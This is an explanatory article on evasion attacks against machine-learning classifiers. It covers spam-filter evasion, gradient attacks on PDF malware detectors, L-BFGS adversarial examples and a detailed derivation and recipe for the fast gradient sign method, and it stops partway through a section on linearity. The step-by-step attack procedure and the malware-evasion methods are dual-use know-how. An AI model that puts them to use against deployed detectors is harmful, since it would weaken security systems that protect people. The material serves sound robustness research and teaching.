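# The Fast Gradient Sign Method and Epsilon-Ball Perturbations: Evasion Attacks on Classifiers and on Reconstructions

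## Evasion attacks before 2014, and the terms they use

An evasion attack changes the input of a trained machine-learning model to make its output wrong, without changing the model. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, is one of the best-known evasion attacks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced it for image classifiers. It moves every pixel by the same small amount, up or down, whichever increases the classifier's error. Such attacks usually limit how far the input may move, and the set of inputs within that limit is the epsilon-ball. By 2014, researchers had spent ten years studying how spam gets past filters, and in 2013 two groups with quite different aims had used gradients to fool non-linear classifiers.

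### Images, losses and two gradients

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. The handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard test dataset, are greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels, so each one is a vector x of 784 numbers. Researchers usually divide the grey levels by 255 to scale them to the range 0 to 1.

A classifier with k classes computes one raw score per class from x, using parameters θ that training has settled. These scores are the logits, z₁ to zₖ. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

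pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ))

The predicted label is the class with the highest probability. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The cross-entropy loss, J(θ, x, y) = −log p_y, measures how badly the prediction fits the correct label y, where p_y is the probability given to the correct class. In the example, the loss is about 0.41 if the first class is correct and about 2.41 if the third is.

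Each training step holds the data fixed and moves the parameters θ a little way against the gradient of the loss J with respect to θ, so the loss falls. An attacker holds θ fixed instead and takes the gradient with respect to the image x, written ∇ₓJ. It has one entry for every pixel, which gives how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Backpropagation computes both gradients. For a small perturbation δ added to the image, the new loss is roughly J + δ·∇ₓJ, where the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. To raise the loss, the attacker therefore brightens pixels with positive entries in ∇ₓJ and darkens those with negative entries.

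### Measuring a perturbation

"Small" needs a definition, and there are three common ones. Take δ = (0.1, −0.3, 0, 0.2).

- The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute values: 0.1 + 0.3 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.6.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length: √(0.01 + 0.09 + 0 + 0.04) ≈ 0.37.
- The ℓ∞ norm, or max norm, is the largest single change: 0.3.

The three norms differ much more on real images. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1 each gives a max norm of 0.1, an ℓ2 norm of 2.8 and an ℓ1 norm of 78.4.

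The epsilon-ball (ε-ball) around a clean input x is the set of all inputs x + δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε under the chosen norm. It is round only under ℓ2. Under the max norm, ℓ∞, it is a box, because each pixel can change by up to ε in either direction independently of the others. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) describes ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits as producing slight changes to all pixels, a sort of blur, and an ℓ1 limit as producing heavy changes to a few pixels, which look like salt and pepper. Attacks nearly always also require every pixel value to stay between 0 and 1, so that the result is still a valid image.

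### Who attacks, when, and knowing what

The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks partly by when the attacker interferes. Evasion attacks alter the inputs to a model in use. Poisoning attacks alter the model's training data or parameters so that it learns something wrong or carries a hidden weakness. A spammer can evade a filter by padding a sales pitch with innocent words, or poison it by getting doctored emails into its training data.

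Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model, including its parameters, and can therefore compute ∇ₓJ. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. A gray-box attacker falls in between, and may, for example, know the kind of model but have to train a copy. Real attackers seldom have white-box access, but studying white-box attacks tests a system against the worst adversary it could meet, as NIST also argues.

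### Spam as an optimisation problem

*Wild Patterns*, a history of the field by Biggio and Roli (2017), identifies its first work as a 2004 paper on spam filtering, *Adversarial Classification*, by Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues. That paper treated filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary, each with its own costs and rewards.

Dalvi and colleagues used a naive Bayes filter, then the usual choice for spam. For each word in a message, the filter takes the logarithm of the ratio of the word's frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail. It adds these numbers up and flags the message when the total passes a threshold. Each edit the spammer could make has a cost and a gain, which is the amount it lowers the total. The spammer needs the set of edits with the lowest total cost that brings the message back under the threshold. Dalvi and colleagues wrote this as an integer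 linear program, with a variable for each edit that is 1 if the spammer makes it and 0 if not. The problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly, but rounding the gains to whole units makes it manageable.

They tested it on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The spammer gained 20 points for each spam that got through and lost one for each added word, so it was worth adding up to 20 words. Without an adversary, and with the mildest of three penalties for blocking legitimate mail, the filter missed 94 spam messages. It missed all 481 when words were added and 408 when words were replaced with synonyms. A second filter, which allowed for the possibility that a message was disguised spam, missed 93 with added words and 164 with synonyms.

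That recovery depends on the generous assumption that the filter knows the spammer's costs and that the spammer plays exactly the computed strategy. When both sides kept adapting in the word-adding game, their strategies never stabilized. Words that helped spammers in one round became suspicious in the next, so spammers dropped them, and the words became useful again.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected to another assumption, that the spammer can see inside the filter. Their attacker can only send messages to a test account and see which ones arrive. They defined the minimal adversarial cost as the lowest cost of any message that the filter lets through, where cost is a weighted ℓ1 distance from the message the spammer would ideally send:

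a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢ⁰|

Here x⁰ is the ideal message and aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i. They proved that when a filter records only whether each word is present and every change has the same cost, an attacker can always find a message that gets through at no more than twice the minimum cost, using a reasonable number of queries. The attacker starts from any message that gets through, then repeatedly undoes one change or replaces two changes with one, as long as the message still gets through.

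The experiments used filters trained on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages. With a 23,000-word dictionary, the attacker needed a median of 23 word changes against naive Bayes and 10 against a maximum-entropy filter, another linear model. The attacks took a median of 261,000 queries against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy. Restricting the attacker to the 1,000 most common words cut these medians to 25,000 and 10,000, still a large number of test emails. These figures exclude the 16.3% of runs for naive Bayes and 27.6% for maximum entropy that failed at the start because the attacker never found a single word that changed the filter's classification. Lowd and Meek thought a real spammer could avoid this failure by editing subject lines or starting from another pair of emails.

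### Gradients against non-linear classifiers

All of this work concerned linear classifiers, where each feature changes the score by a fixed amount and the attacker only has to find the features that change it most relative to the effort of altering them. Many people suspected that non-linear models would be harder to evade. Biggio and Roli describe a 2013 test in which Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov attacked a malware detector for PDF files, and the most aggressive evasion the pair could devise worked on 0.025% of malicious files. Šrndić and Laskov attributed this to the model's complicated non-linear transformation, which seemed hard to invert.

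But an attacker doesn't need to invert it. The gradient already gives the direction in which the score changes fastest. The same two researchers were among the co-authors when Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper whose preprint came out later, turned that observation into an attack. Their classifier has a score g(x), positive for malicious and negative for legitimate. Starting from a malicious sample x⁰, the attacker solves

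minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

where d is a distance suited to the application. This is an ε-ball with other letters. The attacker could stop as soon as g dips below zero, but a small shift of the detector's threshold would undo such an attack, so Biggio and colleagues have the attacker push g as low as the limit allows. The algorithm takes a step of fixed length against the gradient, moves the point back to the edge of the allowed region if it has strayed outside, and repeats until g stops falling.

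They also added a second term to the objective, the mimicry term, which rewards points close to known legitimate samples. A weight λ sets its strength. They added it because training does not constrain g far from the training data, so its value there means little and the descent can get stuck.

They first demonstrated the attack on a linear support vector machine (SVM), a model that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. It was trained on 100 MNIST images to tell "3" from "7". The ℓ1 limit allowed a total change of 5,000 grey levels, enough to turn about twenty pixels from black to white. Without mimicry, the SVM classified the attacked "3" as a "7", though it looked only faintly like one. With mimicry, the image became a visible blend of the two digits, and g fell more slowly.

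Biggio and colleagues ran their more serious test on PDF malware. They took 500 malicious and 500 harmless files and represented each by how often certain keywords occur in its structure. Adding objects to a PDF is easy, but removing content can break it, so they allowed the attack only to increase the keyword counts. The distance limit was then the number of keywords added, up to 50. They set each detector to raise false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files. The linear SVM missed almost every attack after 5 to 10 additions. The gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding the keyword with the best weight, usually one named /Linearized, until it reached its cap. SVMs with a non-linear kernel were harder to evade. An attacker who knew only the features and the type of classifier, and trained a substitute on 100 samples, did only slightly worse than one who knew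 everything.

Neural networks looked much more robust, and the reason turned out to be dull. Their network had one hidden layer of sigmoid units, which squash any number into the range from 0 to 1. With hₖ for the output of hidden unit k, vₖᵢ for the weight from input i to that unit and wₖ for the weight from the unit to the output, the gradient is

∂g/∂xᵢ = g(1 − g) Σₖ wₖ hₖ(1 − hₖ) vₖᵢ

where g is now the network's squashed output. When the network is confident, g is close to 1, the factor g(1 − g) is close to zero, and there is hardly any slope to follow. For most malicious files the descent stopped after a few steps. Adding the mimicry term gave it another direction to go in, and evasion became much more successful. So part of the apparent robustness belonged to the attack, a trap that later defences fell into repeatedly. Even so, *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey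 of PDF attacks, credits these experiments with the first evidence that non-linear malware detectors are open to attack at test time.

### Adversarial examples in deep networks

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) wanted to know what deep networks learn, not to evade a detector. Biggio and Roli report that the team looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label, expecting the background or the object's shape to change. The changes they found were almost invisible.

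This contradicted an assumption so natural that people rarely stated it: if a network classifies an image correctly, it should classify everything within some small radius of that image the same way. To test it, they chose a wrong label l and looked for the solution of

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = l and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

where f(x) is the predicted label and m the number of pixel values. The "box" in the method's usual name, box-constrained L-BFGS, is this range of legal pixel values. It has nothing to do with the max-norm ball, and no ε appears anywhere.

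A label jumps from one class to another, so the first constraint gives an optimiser no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with a penalty and minimised c‖δ‖ + J(θ, x + δ, l) over legal images. The first term keeps the change small, and the second, the loss measured against the wrong label, pulls the prediction towards l. L-BFGS, an optimiser that uses recent gradients to estimate how the function curves, solves this for one value of c and must run again for each new value. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes this as a search for the c that gives the adversarial example of minimum distance. For a network the answer is approximate, because the loss surface has many local minima.

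The attack worked on every network and image they tried. For MNIST, they measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. An average distortion of 0.058 reduced a network with two hidden layers of 100 units to 0% accuracy on its own training images. Random noise was much less effective. Gaussian noise of size 0.1 caused no errors on that network, and in another test, noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% right. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they attacked AlexNet, the network that had made deep learning famous the year before. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, less than two grey levels out of 255, and AlexNet classified all the attacked photographs they printed as "ostrich".

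They called such inputs "adversarial examples" and were most surprised that examples made for one network also fooled others. To test this, they split MNIST's training images in half. They trained networks A and B on the first half, with different layer sizes, and network C on the second half, with the same layer sizes as A. Then they altered the test images to fool A and tested all three networks on the altered images.

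| Test images with | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbations made for A, size 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Gaussian noise, size 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| The same perturbations enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Gaussian noise, size 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Perturbations at their original size do transfer to C, but weakly (5.9% against 2.4% for noise). Enlarged perturbations transfer much more strongly. This makes sense because the smallest possible perturbation stops just past A's decision boundary, and another network's boundary may be in a slightly different place.

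No one had established why such examples exist. Szegedy and colleagues pictured them as "pockets" of very low probability that random sampling almost never hits, yet spread so densely, like the rational numbers among the reals, that one lies near virtually every test image. They said they did not deeply understand how common the pockets are. They also calculated upper bounds on how much each layer of AlexNet could amplify a small difference in its input. The bounds ranged from 2.75 to 11 per layer, and their product over eight layers is nearly 800,000. Bounds this large allow a tiny change to grow into a large one, but they don't show that it does. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, the popular explanation was that deep networks are extremely non-linear, perhaps combined with too little regularisation (constraints that discourage overfitting). One earlier result fit this explanation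 poorly, because a plain linear softmax classifier, with no hidden layers, fell to 0% accuracy at a distortion of 0.062, about the same as for the deep networks.

### Smallest change or fixed budget

The two papers of 2013 found much the same weakness by solving different problems. In common notation, and leaving out the range of legal pixel values:

- **Minimum distance:** minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y.
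- **Fixed budget:** maximise J(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Dalvi's spammer, Lowd and Meek's spammer and the L-BFGS attack are all minimum-distance attacks, though L-BFGS differs slightly by aiming at one chosen wrong label. The PDF attack and FGSM are fixed-budget attacks, but the PDF attack uses g in place of the loss. A minimum-distance attack returns a distance for each image, while a fixed-budget attack returns an image that may or may not fool the classifier.

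With perfect optimisers, minimum-distance and fixed-budget attacks would agree on which images are vulnerable, because some point in the ε-ball gets a wrong label exactly when the minimum distance is ε or less. In practice, they differ in running time and use. One minimum-distance run gives the error rate at every ε, while a fixed-budget attack needs a new run for each. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) gives timings for 500 small colour images. A long run of projected gradient descent, the standard iterated fixed-budget attack, took about 18 hours per value of ε. The minimum-distance attacks took from under a minute for the weakest to 150 hours for the one the paper proposes, in each case for all values of ε.

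Biggio and Roli argue that security tests should use the fixed budget, because an attacker who is allowed a certain amount of change has no reason to use less, and the extra confidence helps when the attacker's copy of the model is imperfect. The transfer table supports the point about imperfect copies, and Demontis and colleagues also describe higher-confidence examples as more likely to transfer. But Biggio and Roli go too far in saying that minimum-distance examples support guarantees only against an average perturbation. Sorting the individual distances gives the error rate at each ε, to the extent that the attack found the true minimum.

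### The price of L-BFGS

Szegedy and colleagues also trained networks on their adversarial examples, using the correct labels. They mixed a pool of these examples into the MNIST training data and continually replaced part of the pool as the network changed. A small network's test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% using weight decay (a penalty on large weights) alone and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. This training helped only when they made adversarial examples for the outputs of each layer as well as for the images.

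The L-BFGS attack was slow. *DeepFool* (2015), which proposed a faster minimum-distance attack, timed the older methods on a laptop. L-BFGS took more than 4 seconds per example for a small MNIST network and more than 50 seconds for a larger network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. FGSM took 20 and 180 milliseconds on the same networks. Attacking each of MNIST's 60,000 training images once with L-BFGS would therefore take nearly three days, and CIFAR-10's 50,000 would take about a month. Training passes over the data many times, and each update to the parameters makes the existing examples a little more out of date. Goodfellow and colleagues say that running this slow optimisation inside the training loop had made training on adversarial examples impractical.

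## 2014: the fast gradient sign method

L-BFGS has to search because a network's loss is a complicated function of the image. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced that function with a linear approximation. The worst perturbation in the ε-ball then follows from a single gradient, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network to compute.

### Deriving the step

Write g for ∇ₓJ at the clean image, so that a small perturbation δ changes the loss by roughly g·δ. The attacker's problem becomes

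maximise g·δ subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Pixels move independently inside the max-norm box, so the attacker can settle them one at a time. Pixel i contributes gᵢδᵢ to g·δ, and this product can't exceed ε|gᵢ|. It reaches that value when δᵢ = ε for a positive gᵢ and δᵢ = −ε for a negative one. Together, these choices give

δ = ε·sign(g)

where sign turns each entry into 1, −1 or 0. A pixel with a gradient of exactly zero makes no difference to the approximation, and by convention the attack leaves it alone. The predicted rise in the loss is ε|g₁| + … + ε|gₙ|, which is ε‖g‖₁.

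If g = (3, −1, 0, 2) and ε = 0.1, then δ = (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0.1), and the predicted rise in the loss is 0.6. The loss is three times as sensitive to the first pixel as to the second, but both change by 0.1, because changing the second pixel less would not allow a larger change to the first. If no entry of g is zero, x + δ is a corner of the max-norm box.

Goodfellow and colleagues derive all this in one loosely worded sentence. They say they linearise the loss around the current θ, but the approximation is around the image.

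### Other norms, other steps

The argument works for any norm, but the best δ changes. Under ℓ2, the best δ points in the same direction as g, because that maximizes their dot product for a fixed length of δ. Under ℓ1, the limit applies to the total change across all pixels, so the attacker does best to put all of the change on the pixel with the steepest slope.

| Norm limiting δ | Best δ | Predicted rise | For g = (3, −1, 0, 2), ε = 0.1 |
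|---|---|---|---|
| Max norm | ε·sign(g) | ε‖g‖₁ | (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0.1), rise 0.60 |
| ℓ2 | ε·g/‖g‖₂ | ε‖g‖₂ | (0.080, −0.027, 0, 0.053), rise 0.37 |
| ℓ1 | ε on the largest entry of g in absolute value, with that entry's sign | ε‖g‖∞ | (0.1, 0, 0, 0), rise 0.30 |

In each row, the rise is ε times the norm of g that is dual to the norm limiting δ. This dual norm is the largest value g·δ can take when δ has norm 1. The max norm and ℓ1 are each other's duals, and ℓ2 is its own. The rises are smaller further down the table because the attacker has less room, not because the attacks are worse. At equal ε, the ℓ1 ball lies inside the ℓ2 ball, which lies inside the max-norm box.

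The ℓ1 row also explains why the 2013 PDF attack, which limited the total number of added keywords, kept adding the same keyword against a linear classifier.

Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, put the three cases into one formula. For a p-norm limit with p above 1,

δᵢ = ε·sign(gᵢ)·(|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_p*)^(1/(p−1)), where 1/p + 1/p* = 1

The exponent controls how much more the attack changes pixels with larger gradients. Suppose one pixel's gradient is eight times another's. At p = 2 the exponent is 1, and the first pixel changes eight times as much as the second. At p = 4 the exponent is 1/3, and it changes only twice as much. As p goes to infinity, the exponent goes to 0 and both pixels change equally, which is FGSM. As p falls towards 1, the exponent goes to infinity and only the pixel with the largest gradient changes. Lyu and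 colleagues had complained that FGSM seemed to lack mathematical motivation. That is a little harsh, since Goodfellow and colleagues presented the step as the optimum for a linearised loss, but the general formula shows much more clearly how the sign comes from the choice of norm.

The ℓ1 step is easy to get wrong in code. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) gives the one-pixel solution and assumes for simplicity that a single entry of the gradient is largest. The function optimize_linear in IRT SystemX's *Source code for advertrain.dependencies.cleverhans.utils* handles ties by splitting the budget equally among the tied pixels. An older version of CleverHans, a widely used library of attacks, has an iterated attack whose ℓ1 option shrinks the whole gradient until its absolute values add up to 1. That direction stays within the budget, but in the example above it would raise the loss by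 only 0.23 instead of 0.30.

Training algorithms use the same geometry to lower the loss by moving the parameters. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) pairs ℓ2 with ordinary gradient descent, the max norm with sign descent, and ℓ1 with coordinate descent, which changes one parameter at a time. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024) proves the max-norm case in two lines. The sign update in the 2020 paper is multiplied by ‖g‖₁, so it shrinks as the gradient shrinks unless the step size absorbs that factor, whereas an FGSM step always has size ε.

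### Logistic regression, where the step is exact

Logistic regression is a linear classifier for two classes, which Goodfellow and colleagues label y = 1 and y = −1. It computes a score s = w·x + b from a weight vector w and a constant b, and gives class 1 the probability 1/(1 + exp(−s)). The loss is

J = log(1 + exp(−y·s))

This loss rises whenever y·s falls, so the attacker needs to lower y·s as far as the box allows. Because the score is linear in x, the largest possible decrease is ε‖w‖₁. The gradient of J is −y·w times a positive number, so the sign step is δ = −ε·y·sign(w), which achieves this decrease and so maximizes the loss within the box. The attack flips the label whenever ε‖w‖₁ is larger than y·s.

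The paper's formulas for this case hold only for y = 1. They give the sign of the gradient as −sign(w), without the factor y, and the loss after the attack as log(1 + exp(y(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b))). For y = −1, the attack would then lower the loss. The correct exponent for both classes is ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b).

If the input is an MNIST digit with 784 pixels and every weight has size 0.02, some positive and some negative, then an attack with ε = 0.1 shifts the score by only 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 per pixel. But all 784 shifts go in the same direction, so they add up to 1.568. An image of class 1 with a clean score of 1.0 has a predicted probability of 0.73 for that class. The attack lowers the score to −0.568 and the probability to 0.36, so the predicted label flips.

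Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the resulting shifts mostly cancel. Their sum has mean zero and standard deviation 0.002 × √784 = 0.056. Flipping the label would take a sum about 18 standard deviations from the mean, which will not happen in practice. The attack's shift is √784 = 28 times the typical shift from noise.

That ratio grows with the size of the image. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph, which has 150,528 input values, it would be 388. These figures assume weights of equal size. In general the ratio is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which is lower when a few pixels have most of the weight. If only 49 of the 784 pixels had nonzero weights, all of equal size, the ratio would be 7.

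Goodfellow and colleagues made the same point algebraically. If the n weights have average magnitude m, the score can change by εmn, which grows with n even though the max norm of the perturbation stays at ε. They proposed that this build-up of tiny changes also causes adversarial examples in deep networks.

"Exact" here describes the choice of δ, not the predicted increase in loss. In the worked example, the linear approximation predicts an increase of 0.42, but the loss rises by 0.70 because it curves upward.

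### Where the step becomes a guess

With more than two classes, FGSM can fail to change the prediction even when the classifier is linear and another perturbation within ε would succeed. Suppose the input is a single number u and the three logits are 0, u − 1 and −5u − 3, with the first class correct. At u = 0, the second class has the higher logit of the two wrong classes, and the gradient of the loss is slightly positive (about 0.08), so FGSM raises u. With ε = 0.9, this gives logits of 0, −0.1 and −7.5, and the classifier is still right. Lowering u by 0.9 would have given 0, −1.9 and 1.5, making the classifier choose the third class. The gradient combines the effects of both wrong classes, and here the second outweighs the third, although only the third can overtake the correct class within ε. Lyu and colleagues found a similar difficulty in linear regression with several outputs, where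 finding the exact worst perturbation means maximising a convex function, which is hard in general.

The cross-entropy loss of a linear classifier is convex, and a convex function on a box always attains its maximum at a corner, although FGSM may pick the wrong one. A deep network's loss may instead peak in the interior of the box, and a full-length sign step would then overshoot the peak.

The gradient also changes along the way. The next term in the approximation is ½δ·(Hδ), where the entry Hᵢⱼ of the matrix H measures how much brightening pixel j changes the slope for pixel i. For an MNIST digit, this term is a sum over 784² = 614,656 pairs of pixels, and FGSM leaves it out. The term grows with the square of ε, while g·δ grows only in proportion to ε. So the sign step is nearly optimal in a small enough box, but the derivation doesn't show how small the box must be.

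The linear approximation is more accurate for some networks than others. In a ReLU network, each hidden unit outputs zero for a negative input and passes on a positive one unchanged. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), a set of lecture notes, points out that this makes the network piecewise linear, so the slopes of its logits stay the same until a unit switches on or off. Even so, the notes say FGSM is often "relatively ineffective" at finding the worst point in the box, strongly discourage its use in attacks or defences, and recommend taking many small steps instead.

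One advantage of discarding the gradient's size is that FGSM takes a full step even when the gradient is tiny, unless the computer has rounded it to zero. Multiplying every pixel's gradient by the same positive factor doesn't change the signs, so FGSM avoids the problem that stalled the 2013 PDF attack on confident networks, where the gradients were too small.

### Running the attack

1. Scale the image the way the network expects, and express ε in the same units.
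2. Run the image through the network and compute the loss J(θ, x, y) for the correct label y.
3. Backpropagate to the image, with θ fixed, to get g.
4. Replace each entry of g with its sign.
5. Multiply the signs by ε and add them to the image.
6. Clip the result: set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.
7. Classify the clipped image. The attack has worked if the label is no longer y.

For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the chosen wrong label and subtracts the signs instead of adding them. The torchbearer library has an example, adapted from PyTorch, that covers steps 4 to 6 in three lines of code.

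Clipping moves a pixel only towards its clean value, so the image stays in the ε-ball. The attack also remains exact for logistic regression, because each pixel still ends up at the most harmful value allowed. But clipping can weaken the attack considerably, because many pixels in an MNIST image are black and the attacker can't darken them. If the 784-pixel image above were entirely black and half the weights were negative, clipping would cut the shift in the score from 1.568 to 0.784.

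Sources differ on whether the method includes clipping pixel values to the legal range. Goodfellow and colleagues' formula has no clipping step. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) includes the legal range in the problem that the targeted attack is meant to solve, but its formula for the step doesn't enforce it. The older version of CleverHans clips only if the user supplies the limits.

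Default values of ε differ even more. That version of CleverHans uses 0.3, while Torchattacks, another attack library, uses 8/255, or about 0.031, on images scaled from 0 to 1. A result for "FGSM" is therefore hard to interpret without its ε. The official tutorial from PyTorch, a deep-learning framework, runs the attack on MNIST with ε from 0 to 0.3 in steps of 0.05, where the run at 0 gives the accuracy on clean images. According to the tutorial, a larger ε intuitively makes the attack more visible and more effective. The increase in effectiveness is guaranteed for logistic regression but is only a tendency for deep networks, since a longer step can land somewhere less harmful.

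If the user supplies no label for step 2, CleverHans uses the network's own prediction. This makes no difference when the network classifies the image correctly, but when the prediction is wrong, the attack pushes the image away from the wrong class and may correct the error.

Secondary descriptions of the method can omit the sign. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) prints the attack as x + ε·∇ₓJ, although Goodfellow is a co-author. This is a different and usually much weaker attack. In the 784-pixel example, each entry of the gradient is about 0.0054 in size, so the printed formula would change each pixel by 0.00054 and the score by 0.008. With the sign, the score changes by 1.568, nearly 190 times as much. Without the sign, ε also no longer limits the change to each pixel, so the formula doesn't describe an attack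 within a max-norm ball. The 2014 paper mistakenly omits ε in its linear example, where it gives the best perturbation as sign(w).

### The attacks of 2014

The best-known result involves a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, a deep network trained on ImageNet, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence (the probability it assigned to that label). After a sign step with ε = 0.007, it labelled the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though the two versions look identical. Goodfellow and colleagues also showed the pattern of signs as an image, which looks like coloured static. The network labelled this image "nematode" with only 8.2% confidence, so the attack didn't work by adding a faint image of a gibbon to the photograph.

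The value 0.007 corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1 that step would be 1/255, or 0.004, so GoogLeNet's inputs must span a wider range. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* describes the change as too small to alter the 8-bit picture. This does not quite match the original description, because a change of one full grey level would alter the picture. Either way, the attack changed the 32-bit numbers that enter the network, and an ordinary image file might not have preserved the change.

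The panda example shows that the attack can work on a large network, but not how often it does. The paper's error rates come from smaller images and mostly from maxout networks, in which each hidden unit outputs the largest of several linear functions.

| Classifier | Images | ε | Error under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% (1.6% clean) | not given |
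| Softmax, no hidden layer | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Twelve maxout networks together | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | not given |
| MP-DBM, a generative model | MNIST | 0.25 | 97.5% (0.88% clean) | not given |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The logistic regression result is the cleanest, because for that model the sign step is the worst possible perturbation within the max-norm epsilon-ball. It is also the easiest to picture, because the attack depends only on the label and the signs of the weights, so it adds one fixed pattern to every 3 and the reverse pattern to every 7. Goodfellow and colleagues printed the pattern and noted that people would not readily connect it with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

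Under attack, the maxout network had an error rate of about 90%, the same as random guessing among ten digits, but its average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. The shallower softmax classifier was wrong slightly more often, but with much lower confidence.

The CIFAR-10 figure is not comparable with the MNIST ones, even apart from the different images, because ε is on a different scale. Preprocessing gave the CIFAR-10 data a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so ε = 0.1 is about a fifth of a standard deviation, not a tenth of the range from black to white.

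Goodfellow and colleagues used the ensemble and the generative model to test two other explanations of adversarial examples. One was that adversarial examples come from the quirks of individual networks, which averaging many networks would cancel out. To test this, they trained twelve maxout networks that differed in their random starting weights, dropout masks and order of training data. An attack designed against all twelve produced the 91.1% error in the table, and an attack designed against just one member still produced an ensemble error of 87.9%. Averaging gave little protection. But the twelve networks shared a design and a training set, so the result is weaker evidence about ensembles of more varied models.

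The other idea was that classifiers are fooled because they learn only to tell classes apart, and that a model trained to capture what digits look like would recognise an attacked image as fake. The multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine (MP-DBM) is a generative model of this kind. It classifies digits well without a separate classifier on top, and it is differentiable, so FGSM could attack it directly. The MP-DBM did worse under attack than the maxout network. Generative training is therefore not enough by itself, though the paper concedes that some other form of it might still help.

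The one partial exception was the RBF (radial basis function) network, which is confident about a class only near a learned centre for that class. Goodfellow and colleagues call such networks "naturally immune" to adversarial examples, even though theirs had 55.4% error under attack. They mean that the network has low confidence when it is fooled, averaging 60.6% on clean images but only 1.2% on its mistakes. A system could use that drop to reject attacked images. But the network is a weak classifier, and their attempts at deeper versions failed because the models that resisted the attack also had high training error.

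Rotating x, treated as a vector, by a small angle towards the gradient also reliably produced adversarial examples. An appendix applies single gradient steps to pure noise. Before any step was added, the convolutional maxout network for CIFAR-10 assigned more than 50% probability to some class for 93.4% of random-noise images. About half of these images were classified as "frog", and none as "airplane". Adding one step towards a chosen class produced that class 75.3% of the time on average, ranging from 100% for frogs and trucks to 24.7% for airplanes. The paper is again inconsistent about the sign, as the text adds the gradient itself while a caption describes a gradient sign step. On MNIST, a maxout network could be trained never to be confident about plain noise, but it remained vulnerable to noise with a sign step added.

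These error rates required large perturbations. At ε = 0.25 the change to a digit is clearly visible, though people can still read the digit. Before clipping, the root-mean-square change per pixel is also about 0.25, over four times the average of 0.058 that L-BFGS needed to reduce a small MNIST network to 0% accuracy. This comparison is rough because the networks differed and FGSM uses the full ε even when a smaller change would work. Xu and colleagues' review reports that, with DeepFool, max-norm changes below 0.1 were enough to fool a well-trained MNIST network on over 90% of the test images. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* describes the fast gradient sign attack as designed to be "*fast*, rather than optimal".

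## 2014 to 2026: is linearity the cause?

FGSM relies on a linear approximation, and there is no obvious reason this should work on a deep network, yet it caused high error rates on nearly every model in the 2014 tests. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as evidence that networks are vulnerable to a linear attack because they behave too linearly. If they are right, networks are easier to fool because of a property that designers wanted in order to make training easier. ReLU and maxout units are linear over long stretches for this reason, and people who used sigmoid units tuned them to stay on the steep, nearly straight part of the curve.

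### The evidence of 2014

In the most direct test, Goodfellow and colleagues varied ε widely along the sign direction for one image of a handwritten 4 and plotted the ten logits of a maxout network. The logits changed in straight segments, but this alone proves little because a maxout network is piecewise linear by construction. The network gave the right label only near the original image, and the wrong labels were stable over a wide range of ε. That stability is more informative because it counts against the idea that adversarial examples occur only in tiny, scattered pockets.

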